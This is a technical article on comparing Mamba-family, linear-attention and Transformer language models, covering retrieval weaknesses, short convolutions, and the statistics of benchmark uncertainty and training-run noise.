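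In the score table, basic Mamba-3 gains 2.0 points between 880 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The MIMO version, which uses more computation, leads it by 1.3 points at the larger size, roughly the gain expected from 40% more parameters. Whether that lead justifies the extra computation depends on whether training or text generation matters more. The added arithmetic increases the computation needed for training but barely slows text generation, where the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. If both versions were trained with the same amount of computation, the lead would be smaller than the table suggests.

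Models with equal operation counts can also take different amounts of time to train. The original Mamba ran almost three times slower than Mamba-2 in NVIDIA's experiments, so Waleffe and colleagues left it out of the runs on 3.5 trillion tokens.

Recurrent memory, the fixed-size store that a recurrent model carries from token to token, is another quantity to match. Allen-Zhu used 256*d* numbers per layer for gated linear attention (GLA), one of the simplest designs of this type, and 192*d* for GDN. The Mamba-2 model had 128*d* per layer but twice as many layers, so its total equals GLA's. These sizes are close to what the original authors recommend, but they are not equal across the three models.

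Lahoti and colleagues varied the memory size and found that, in models with 440 million parameters, basic Mamba-3 matched or beat Mamba-2's perplexity with half the memory. Memory size largely determines how fast such a model generates text, so this result is more useful to someone running the model than a small lead at equal size. They warn that a similar comparison with GDN is less exact, because GDN divides its memory differently.

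A Transformer's memory grows with each token it reads, so it has no fixed size to match. In the academic setting, it stores 2*d* numbers per layer for each token, so it passes GLA's 256*d* after 128 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it stores 32 times as much as GLA.

### The short convolution in Mamba-2

A design's performance can also depend heavily on a component that its name doesn't mention. Mamba-2's name and description emphasise its state-space memory, but each layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes a token's internal numbers with those of the three tokens before it. Allen-Zhu removed the convolution and found that Mamba-2 fell to the level of GLA, both on artificial tasks and in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text.

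GLA shows why mixing neighbouring tokens helps. Its memory is a matrix *W*, which it updates at each token *t* by the rule

*W*ₜ = αₜ *W*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ.

The vector *k*ₜ is a key, *v*ₜ is the value to store under it, and αₜ controls how quickly older contents fade. The key and the value come from the same position. If a text gives a name and then a number, the name has to be the key and the number the value, but they are at different positions. A convolution brings information about the name to the position of the number, so one layer can store the pair. Without the convolution, an earlier layer has to move that information first.

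GDN adds a correction that removes what the memory already holds under a key before writing the new value:

*W*ₜ = αₜ *W*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − βₜ *k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + βₜ *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ.

Here *I* is the identity matrix and βₜ sets the strength of the correction. GDN also has a short convolution, but removing it hardly changed its scores after ordinary training.

Allen-Zhu also added convolutions of the same length, called Canon layers, at several points in each model. With them, GLA overtook Mamba-2 and matched GDN. In a table comparing ordinary Mamba-2 with ordinary GLA, Mamba-2's advantage would therefore seem to come from its state-space memory, when it comes mostly from the convolution. Scores at this scale change by a few points from one training run to another, so "the same level" means that the experiment found no reliable difference.

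The standard Transformers in these comparisons have no such convolution. This may matter little for the averages, since Canon layers did not clearly improve a standard Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. They did raise Transformers without position information to about the level of standard ones.

Mamba-3 drops the separate convolution but keeps some of its effect. The model's update writes information from both the current token and the previous one into memory, which amounts to a convolution over two tokens. In an experiment at 440 million parameters, Lahoti and colleagues removed this feature along with some added constants (biases), and perplexity worsened from 15.72 to 16.68. Adding an ordinary convolution to the full design also worsened perplexity slightly, to 15.85. The lack of a separate convolution in Mamba-3 therefore doesn't show that mixing neighbouring tokens is unnecessary.

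### Retrieving facts from the prompt

Two matched models can have almost the same average score and still differ by 30 points or more on tests of finding information in a text. Two such tests are SWDE, where models extract particular details from web pages, and FDA, where they extract them from documents about medical devices. The table shows the results of Lahoti and colleagues at 1.5 billion parameters, next to the paper's seven-test average. The hybrid has one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers.

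| Model | Seven-test average | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| GDN | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Mamba-3, basic | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |
| Mamba-3 and attention hybrid | 56.4 | 58.5 | 65.9 |

Basic Mamba-3 and the hybrid have the same average, but the hybrid scores more than twice as high on both retrieval tests, SWDE and FDA. The Transformer has the lowest average in the table, yet it scores far higher on both tests than every model without attention.

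Allen-Zhu found the same weakness in GLA, Mamba-2 and GDN, even after adding Canon layers. FDA scores can vary by up to 9 points between runs of the same Transformer, but the gaps in the table between the Transformer and the models without attention are at least 29 points. In Rochau's study, the model with the higher average was much worse at retrieval. At 2 billion tokens, basic Mamba-3 led the attention model by 1.6 points on the seven-test average but trailed it by 12.6 to 37.2 on SWDE and by 2.5 to 20.9 on FDA.

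Larger models have the same problem. Waleffe and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter models a list of made-up names and phone numbers, then asked for one person's number. The Transformer was almost always right for lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training passages. Mamba and Mamba-2 began making mistakes after about 500 tokens. In *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), which tests the same released Mamba-2 model, each entry has a name, a separator, ten digits at one token each and a line break, so at that length per entry, 500 tokens would list roughly thirty people.

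The hybrid's four attention layers apparently fixed the problem, which training on 3.5 trillion tokens had not done. A version of the hybrid with further training on long texts looked up numbers perfectly in lists of more than 150,000 tokens. The scores of Mamba-2 and the hybrid differ by 0.1 points on the five short tests.

Mamba and Mamba-2 seem to have difficulty storing exact details and reading them back without error, and lack of space is probably not the main cause. Their wrong numbers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the models had kept an approximate record of the entry. Stating at the start whose number was needed helped, but the models still made mistakes on lists shorter than 4,096 tokens. Allen-Zhu estimates that one artificial lookup task requires less than 1,700 bits, while the Mamba-2 model's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers.

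### Why the six tests miss this difference

In five of the six tests, the prompts are short and the model relies on what it learned in training or on a sentence or two of context, so it never has to search a list or long document for an exact detail.

LAMBADA comes closest to testing recall, since the missing word usually appears earlier in the passage. But a passage has only about 75 tokens, and the Transformer's store doesn't outgrow GLA's until 128. In the models of Lahoti and colleagues, the Transformer leads Mamba-2 on LAMBADA by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trails by 0.3 at 880 million. A 35-point difference on FDA therefore does not correspond to a consistent difference on LAMBADA.

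The cloze format can also miss a weakness, as it did in NVIDIA's tests on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. With lettered options and five worked examples, the Transformer trained on 1.1 trillion tokens scored 46.3%, while Mamba scored 28.0% and Mamba-2 29.2%, both not far above guessing. In the cloze format, which leaves the options out of the prompt, the Transformer scored 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%. Waleffe and colleagues concluded that all three models had the same knowledge, but that Mamba and Mamba-2 had trouble linking the text of an option to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was 1.4 points behind the Transformer on the lettered version, so more training largely fixed this problem, unlike the one with phone numbers.

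### Questions that need two steps

Some abilities can't distinguish models of this size because none of the models has them. Allen-Zhu gave the 1.3-billion-parameter models the birth years of three people, then told them which of those three shared a birth year with each of three other people. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. All of them got between 30% and 36% right, about what they would get by picking one of the three years at random. They failed even when the prompt contained only these facts and an explanation of the task.

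When the prompt stated the year directly, the transformers did better than the recurrent models, even when the surrounding text was no longer than 500 tokens. Their equal scores on the two-step version therefore don't show that the two designs are equally good at combining facts.

In separate experiments, Allen-Zhu trained small models only on artificial puzzles that require following a chain of links. With Canon layers in every design, Transformers learned to follow chains of 8 or 16 links, depending on the puzzle, while the recurrent designs learned to follow about 4. Ordinary text contains far fewer problems of this kind, so the puzzles may exaggerate how much the designs differ in practice. But the results show that designs can differ in an ability that does not emerge from training on only 100 billion tokens of web text.

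## Error from the finite number of questions

Researchers score models on 1,267 WinoGrande questions. The same model would get a slightly different score on another 1,267 questions of the same kind. This sampling error is easy to estimate from the model's accuracy and the number of questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard method to language models, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. For these six tests, the pool is hypothetical and consists of all the questions that the same writers and filters could have produced. Someone who cared only about WinoGrande's 1,267 questions could ignore sampling error, but the score is meant to indicate how well a model handles sentences outside the test.

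### The standard error of one score

Each question is scored 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. The mean score over the whole pool is then *p*, the share of questions the model would get right. The variance of a single score is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of the square is also *p*, so the variance is *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

For *n* independent questions the variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). The accuracy is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*² and leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and *p*:

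SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

Pythia-1.4B scores 57.2% on WinoGrande, so its standard error is √(0.572 × 0.428 / 1,267) = 0.0139, or 1.39 points. Here are the results for all six tests, with the standard errors in points:

| Test | Questions | Pythia-1.4B | Standard error | Mamba-1.4B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 64.9 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 52.1 | 0.50 | 59.1 | 0.49 |
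| PIQA | 1,838 | 71.0 | 1.06 | 74.2 | 1.02 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 60.5 | 1.00 | 65.5 | 0.98 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 28.5 | 1.32 | 32.8 | 1.37 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 57.2 | 1.39 | 61.5 | 1.37 |

About 95% of the time, a measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The 95% interval for Pythia-1.4B on WinoGrande is therefore 57.2 ± 2.7. Biderman and colleagues report such margins for some of their scores. For GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Challenge, they report 38.0 ± 2.78, where 2.78 is 1.96 times the standard error from the formula.

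### From six scores to an average

The six tests have separate questions, so their errors are independent and their variances add. For Pythia-1.4B, the squared standard errors are 0.46, 0.25, 1.12, 1.01, 1.74 and 1.93, which sum to about 6.5. The square root of that sum is 2.55, and dividing by six gives a standard error of 0.43 points for the average score. For Mamba-1.4B, it is 0.42 points.

More than half of the 6.5 comes from ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, the two smallest tests. HellaSwag contributes only 4%. If HellaSwag had infinitely many questions, the standard error of the average would fall only from 0.425 to 0.417.

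For the difference between two models, the simplest method treats their errors as unrelated and adds the variances once more:

SE of the difference = √(0.425² + 0.422²) = 0.60.

The unpaired 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.60, or about 1.2 points, on either side of the measured gap. It requires only the published scores, but it is wider than necessary when both models answered the same questions.

### Comparing the models question by question

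Some questions are hard for every model. If a test happens to contain many of them, both models' scores drop and the gap between them barely changes. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the two models' scores on each question.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 490 | 110 | 600 |
| A wrong | 80 | 320 | 400 |
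| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

A leads by 3 points, 60% to 57%. The models are both right or both wrong on 810 questions, which add nothing to the gap. Only the other 190 matter, and A wins 110 of them to B's 80. If *a* is the share of questions that only A gets right and *b* the share that only B gets right, the standard error of the gap is

SE paired = √( ( *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² ) / *n* ).

In the example, the paired standard error is √( (0.11 + 0.08 − 0.03²) / 1,000 ), or 1.38 points, so the interval is 3.0 ± 2.7, which excludes zero. For the same answers, the unpaired standard error is 2.20 points and the interval is 3.0 ± 4.3, which includes zero.

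The same result can be written with the correlation *r* between the two models' question scores:

SE paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* SE_A SE_B ).

If the two standard errors are about equal, the paired error is the unpaired error multiplied by √(1 − *r*). The correlation *r* in the example is 0.61, so pairing reduces the error by nearly 40%.

Readers can't calculate *r* from the published averages alone, but it is usually about 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually close to the error of one model alone, which implies that correlation. Wang notes that models scoring near chance on multiple-choice tests are an exception, because their answers behave more like independent guesses. This could apply to small models on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, the benchmarks that contribute most of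 the error.

Rochau's results suggest a somewhat higher correlation. They cover models of about 500 million parameters on these six tests plus OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions. The paired 95% intervals on the seven-test average mostly extend 0.7 to 0.8 points on either side. Unpaired intervals for the same scores would extend about 1.3 points, so the correlation must be between 0.6 and 0.7. Those models all trained on the same text, so models from different teams may agree less often.

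Rochau obtained the intervals with a bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw *n* questions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the gap between the two models on this draw.
3. Repeat many times (20,000 in this case).
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, since the formula gives the same answer with less work. Wang shows that the bootstrap has the same variance as the paired formula, and that the sign test, from 1946, also agrees closely. The sign test ignores the questions on which the models agree and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. For 110 wins against 80, the gap is (110 − 80)/√(110 + 80) = 2.2 standard errors, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 3%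 of the time if the models were equally good. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a gap significant if it is below 5%.

### The smallest gap the suite can detect

A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Researchers planning an experiment usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The table applies this to the six-test average of two models with about 1.4 billion parameters.

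| Correlation between the models' answers | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 0.60 | ±1.17 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | ±0.98 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | ±0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | ±0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | ±0.53 | 0.8 |

The suite can reliably detect a gap of 1.0 to 1.2 points when the two models' answers are paired by question and have a realistic correlation, but the gap must be 1.7 points when only published averages are available. KDA+'s lead of 0.46 points over GDN-2 on these six tests is too small to be significant at any of the correlations in the table. Each test would need about four to six times as many questions for the suite to detect a true gap of half a point 80% of the time.

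Single tests are much less sensitive. At a correlation of 0.5, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is 3.9 points on WinoGrande and 1.4 on HellaSwag. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points, but this assumes that each question is scored by the probability the model gives to the right answer, which is a finer measure than right or wrong. With right-or-wrong scores near 50% and the same correlation of 0.5, a test needs about 2,200 questions. ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande each have a little over half that many.

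Researchers who can't get more questions can reduce the standard error by scoring the probability the model gives to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counting the more probable answer as the model's choice gives a variance of 1/4 per question. Scoring the probability itself gives 1/12, which cuts the standard error by a factor of 1.7. However, mean probability is a different quantity from accuracy, so researchers couldn't compare it with the published tables.

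### Three gaps from the Mamba table

The table below applies these intervals to three pairs of models in the Mamba paper. The gaps come from unrounded averages. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5, because the paper gives only total scores.

| Comparison | Gap | Unpaired 95% interval | Paired 95% interval, if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B over Pythia-1.4B | 4.50 | 3.33 to 5.67 | 3.67 to 5.33 |
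| Pythia-1.4B over RWKV-1.5B | 0.87 | −0.31 to 2.05 | 0.03 to 1.70 |
| Mamba-1.4B over Pythia-2.8B | 0.55 | −0.62 to 1.72 | −0.28 to 1.38 |

Mamba-1.4B leads Pythia-1.4B by 7.5 unpaired standard errors. Chance in the choice of questions cannot explain a gap that large, but the difference in training recipe might.

Pythia-1.4B's average lead over RWKV-1.5B is not statistically significant based on the published scores alone, but it would be in a paired test if the correlation between the two models' per-question results were above 0.46. On LAMBADA, Pythia scores 5.3 points higher, which is 5.5 unpaired standard errors, while on the other five tests the two models' averages differ by only 0.02. The data therefore show that this Pythia model is better at LAMBADA, but give no evidence that it is better on any other test in the suite.

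Wang would instead divide each gap by its own standard error, add the results, and divide the sum by the square root of the number of tests. This method gives more weight to precise tests such as LAMBADA. For Pythia and RWKV, it gives an overall lead of 2.0 standard errors, compared with 1.4 for the plain average. Whether the lead is significant therefore depends partly on how one combines the tests.

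Mamba-1.4B's lead over Pythia-2.8B is too small to distinguish from zero, and a paired test would change that only if the correlation between the two models' per-question results were above 0.78. But the claim that Mamba matches Transformers twice its size requires only that Mamba not be far behind. Even the unpaired interval makes a deficit of more than about 0.6 points unlikely, so the claim holds up for this pair of models.

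### When the formula gives the wrong error

The simple formula assumes that questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, and the test effectively contains fewer questions than it seems to. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE clustered = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

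where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected error was three times as large as the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

The questions in the six tests are mostly independent, though a few LAMBADA passages can come from the same novel. WinoGrande's twin sentences could make the simple formula overstate the error. A model that ignores the key word gets exactly one sentence right in each complete pair, so its results on the two sentences are negatively correlated and the true error is smaller than the formula gives.

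A larger problem is that the score also depends on choices such as the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared the usual standard errors with ones corrected for these choices. The usual ones were 53% to 70% smaller in two applications, one on the safety of models' answers and one on political ideology, so the corrected errors were about two to three times as large. Adding questions does not reduce this part of the error. It narrows the confidence interval but leaves the bias, so the interval is more likely to miss the true value.

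These large figures come mainly from using language models as judges, which often disagree with one another. The six tests have fixed answers and no judge, so Messing's results for MMLU, also a multiple-choice test, are a better guide. On MMLU, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and the prompt terms only 2.7%. Average accuracy still ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, a difference of 1.4 points, which is larger than a one-point gap between models. If every model in a table gets the same prompt, much of this shift should cancel out, but a prompt can suit one model better than another.

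### Picking winners from a large table

Papers usually print the best score in each column in bold. Even if all the models are equally good, one has to come first, and its score will tend to be lucky. In a table of six equally good models with a correlation of 0.5, the top WinoGrande score would be about 1.2 points above the average.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the effect with programs that guess the results of 20 coin tosses. The chance that one such program gets at least 18 right is 0.02%. With 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and reporting only the best program's score would make it seem able to predict coin tosses. Its score would fall back towards 50% on new tosses. Similarly, the best score in a table of models tends to overstate how well that model would do on new questions.

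*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated the probability that a paper's top-ranked method was no better than the second. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the image-classification papers at a 2023 conference. The share may be lower for language models, because medical test sets are often small.

Running many significance tests creates the same problem. Comparing a new model with five others on six benchmarks gives 30 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, on average 1.5 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Holm's correction, published in 1979, keeps the probability of even one false finding at or below 5%. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/*m*, the next at most 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that comparison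 and all later ones count as unresolved.

To see why this works, suppose *k* of the comparisons involve no real difference. When the procedure first reaches one of these, at least *k* comparisons remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/*k*. The probability that any of their *k* p-values falls below 0.05/*k* is at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, which is 5%. This bound holds even if the comparisons are related, as they are when they share a model.

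Here is the procedure applied to Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B on each test, with unpaired p-values:

| Test | Mamba's lead | p-value | Holm's limit | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 7.0 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | yes |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | yes |
| LAMBADA | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0125 | yes |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.3 | 0.024 | 0.0167 | no |
| WinoGrande | 4.3 | 0.027 | 0.0250 | no |
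| PIQA | 3.2 | 0.030 | 0.0500 | no |

All six leads would be significant in an ordinary 5% test, but only three remain significant after the correction. PIQA's p-value is below its own limit, but it fails because the procedure had already stopped at ARC-Challenge. A paired analysis would very likely make the three leads that fail significant too, since a correlation of just over 0.1 between the two models' scores on the same questions is enough.

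Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, released a free program that runs paired tests and Holm's correction on the question-by-question output of the evaluation harness. As a demonstration, Chandrahas compared the published MMLU scores of nine models, correcting for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, although MMLU has over 14,000 questions. Each would have been significant without the correction. The tests were unpaired because the models' answers to individual questions were not public, and a paired analysis might have separated more of the models.

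Rochau applied Holm's correction to paired results and marked only the differences that remained significant. At 2 billion training tokens, one of the study's designs scored 0.7 points higher than another on an average of six recall tests, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.3. Although the interval excludes zero, the difference was not significant after correction for seven comparisons.

### What these errors leave out

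These calculations all treat the two models as fixed and vary only the questions. As Rochau's two versions of basic Mamba-3 showed, a significant result doesn't mean that the same design would score higher again after retraining. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added the variation between training runs to a similar calculation for medical imaging, and the probability of a false claim rose sharply.

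Running the test again on the same checkpoint does not measure either kind of error. The harness makes no random choices, so a second run gives the same answers apart from an occasional rounding difference. Even if five runs give identical scores, the standard error from the finite set of questions is still 1.4 points on WinoGrande. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. The second model leads by two every time the test is repeated, but the choice of questions could easily produce a lead of that size.

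## Variation between training runs of the same model

Training a model twice with the same design, text and settings usually produces two models that score differently on the same questions, a variation called training noise. When two designs are each trained once, the gap between their scores includes noise from both runs, and adding test questions does not remove it.

### Where the noise comes from

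Training starts from random parameters, which depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Runs with different seeds end with different parameters, and the finished models seldom get exactly the same questions right.

The order of the training text also affects the final model, because each update depends on the passages in the current batch and later updates build on the result. If the collection holds more text than the run will use, reshuffling it can also change which documents the model is trained on.

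The third source of variation is when training stops. Each update pulls the parameters slightly towards the latest batch, so scores rise and fall between checkpoints even when the model is barely improving. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Tianyu Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a 1.6-billion-parameter model after every 16 billion tokens. At the last three checkpoints, the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was 62.8%, 60.6% and 64.8%, while its average over ten tests rose from 54.7 to 55.0 and then 55.7. The model was probably still learning, but that can't explain why its CommonsenseQA score fell by two points and then rose by four.

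The learning rate is usually low by the end of training, which makes the last updates small and the scores steadier. Some developers also average the scores of several checkpoints.

### Studies that repeated the training

Among pretraining experiments, Allen-Zhu's, with 1.3-billion-parameter models, show the largest variation between runs. Allen-Zhu reports that changing the random initialization, the data order or both can move accuracy on a test by 2 to 4 points, and warns that a published gain of 2 points is often no more than this variation. Some of the runs keep the data fixed and change only the initial parameters.

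Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, separated the sources of variation more systematically. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten differing in their initial parameters and ten in the order of the data, and scored about 3,200 checkpoints. For each test they calculated the standard deviation across initialisations, across data orders, across all the checkpoints of a run, and across only its last few checkpoints.

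Score variation from initial parameters, from data order and across all checkpoints each rose and fell from test to test with variation among the last checkpoints of a single run. The R² values, which would be 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, were 0.82 for initial parameters, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for all checkpoints. Retrained models therefore tend to disagree on the same tests where one model's score fluctuates at the end of its run. A team that can afford only one run can compare scores across its last checkpoints to see which are less reliable.

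These correlations don't show that the four kinds of noise are equally large. Heineman and colleagues also divided each standard deviation by the test's mean score, so tests with very low scores may look noisy on all four measures, which would strengthen the correlations. On ARC-Challenge, they found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points, or about 20 questions, during the last 30 checkpoints.

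*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) reported much steadier averages. The study tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model learn from ordinary text. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model without the warm-up, each on 21 billion tokens with different initial parameters and data order, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The table shows the model's scores on the four tests that are also among the usual six. The ARC-Easy prompts included five worked examples.

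| Test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 48.5 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 47.0 | 47.7 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 69.8 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 60.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean of these four | 56.6 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 0.4 |

Every score in the table is a mean over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which removes much of the noise from the choice of stopping point. Most papers report only the final checkpoint. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated the gain from the warm-up both ways for twelve combinations of model size and training text. The gain at the final checkpoint differed from the mean gain by 0.54 points on average. In the most extreme case, it was 2.64 points, while the mean gain was 0.98. Part of the difference may be real, since the gain can change during training. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether the warm-up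 appeared to help depended on the method in six of the twelve cases.

The metadata paper, which tested whether putting a document's web address before its text speeds up learning, reported the least variation between runs. Gao and colleagues took their ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times, each time on different text. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Gao and colleagues concluded that the variance of their experiments should be low, and compared methods using one run each.

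That figure understates how much scores vary between full training runs, because the three runs share the same initial parameters and the same first 144 billion tokens. The learning rate was also low by then. It followed a cosine schedule down to a tenth of its peak, so the last tenth of the updates accounts for only about 2% of the summed learning rate. Even so, the three models differed by 1.3 points on ARC-Easy and by 1.7 on CommonsenseQA.

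Scores can vary far more between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large released models to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Two runs nearly agreed and the other did badly on logic questions, so the noise looks more like an occasional failure than constant small variation. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the size of this variation is weak evidence about the six tests here. But nobody has shown that pretraining noise follows a bell curve, and an average over two or three runs can easily miss a rare failure.

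### Why the figures differ so much

A swing of 4 points and a standard deviation of 0.1 seem incompatible, but they measure different things. A swing is a range, the distance between the best run and the worst, and it tends to grow as a team adds runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of runs:

| Number of runs | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
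|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected range, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.08 | 4.09 |

If Allen-Zhu's swings of 2 to 4 points are ranges over about eight runs, they correspond to standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4. The range of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge over 30 checkpoints corresponds to only about 0.4. (Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same parameters, so this last conversion is rough, and separate runs should vary more.)

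The swings are also for single tests, while the smallest figures are for averages. If the errors on ten tests are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. Standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 on single tests then become 0.2 to 0.4 on the average. The three averages from Yamaguchi and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the two studies roughly agree.

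Assuming that errors on different tests are independent may be too optimistic. In the table of three runs, the third run has the best score on all four tests, and the second has the lowest score or ties for it. If the errors had been independent, the four-test mean would have had a standard deviation of about 0.2, half the actual figure. With only three runs, this pattern could be due to chance, but a run that ends up slightly better at predicting text should also do slightly better on most tests, and averaging more tests would not remove that advantage.

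Batch size may explain some of the remaining difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 512 passages of 4,096 tokens for each update, almost eleven times as many as Allen-Zhu. An update based on more text depends less on which passages it happens to include, and they suggest this kept their results stable.

Three runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so an estimate of 0.25 points is compatible with a true value between 0.13 and 1.6. With ten runs, as in each half of the experiment by Heineman and colleagues, the interval narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

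### Good runs and lucky questions

Training noise and sampling error overlap, and a simple model of a score shows where. Let *y* be 1 if a particular run of a design answers a particular question correctly and 0 if not. Then

*y* = μ + *S* + *Q* + *I*.

Here μ is the design's mean accuracy over all possible runs and questions. The seed effect *S* is how much better or worse this run is across all questions. The question effect *Q* is how easy the question is for this design across runs. The interaction *I* is whatever remains, as when a run gets a question right that other runs of the same design usually get wrong.

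Suppose a team retrains one design many times and tests every run on the same *n* questions. The question effects are the same for every run, so they cancel. The variance between the runs' scores is

Var(*S*) + Var(*I*)/*n*.

Because of the second term, scores vary even if all runs are equally good on the whole pool of possible questions. Each run gets a slightly different set of questions right, so a finite test favors some runs by chance.

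The interaction alone produces a standard deviation of SE × √(1 − *r*) between runs, where SE is the standard error of one score and *r* is the correlation between the answers of two runs. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, SE is about 1.35 points. If *r* is 0.65, in the middle of the range that Rochau's paired intervals imply, the standard deviation is 0.8 points, and eight equally good runs would typically span 2.3 points. On HellaSwag, which has more questions, they would span about 0.8. A two-point spread between runs on a small test is therefore no sign that some runs turned out better than others. Runs of one design may agree more closely than Rochau's different designs did, which would make these figures smaller.

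Comparing two designs adds one more effect. Some questions suit one design better than the other in every run, and *D* stands for this difference on a given question. If the two designs have equally noisy runs, the variances are as follows:

- The square of the paired sampling error is [Var(*D*) + 2 Var(*I*)]/*n*.
- The variance of the gap when both designs are retrained and the questions stay the same is 2 Var(*S*) + 2 Var(*I*)/*n*.
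- The variance of the gap when both the runs and the questions change is Var(*D*)/*n* + 2 Var(*S*) + 2 Var(*I*)/*n*.

The first two add up to more than the third because their sum counts the interaction twice, so the sum is an upper bound on the total error. It is still useful because a team can estimate both parts without measuring the interaction separately.

### The gap needed with one run and with three

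Take two designs with about 1.4 billion parameters and compare their averages on the six tests. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers, the paired sampling error is 0.42 points. Suppose the average varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, slightly more than Yamaguchi and colleagues found. With one run of each design, the upper bound on the standard error of the gap is

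√(0.42² + 2 × 0.3²) = 0.60,

so a gap must exceed 1.96 × 0.60, or about 1.2 points, to be significant. With three runs of each design, the second term shrinks to a third:

√(0.42² + 2 × 0.3²/3) = 0.49,

and the gap must exceed about 0.95 points.

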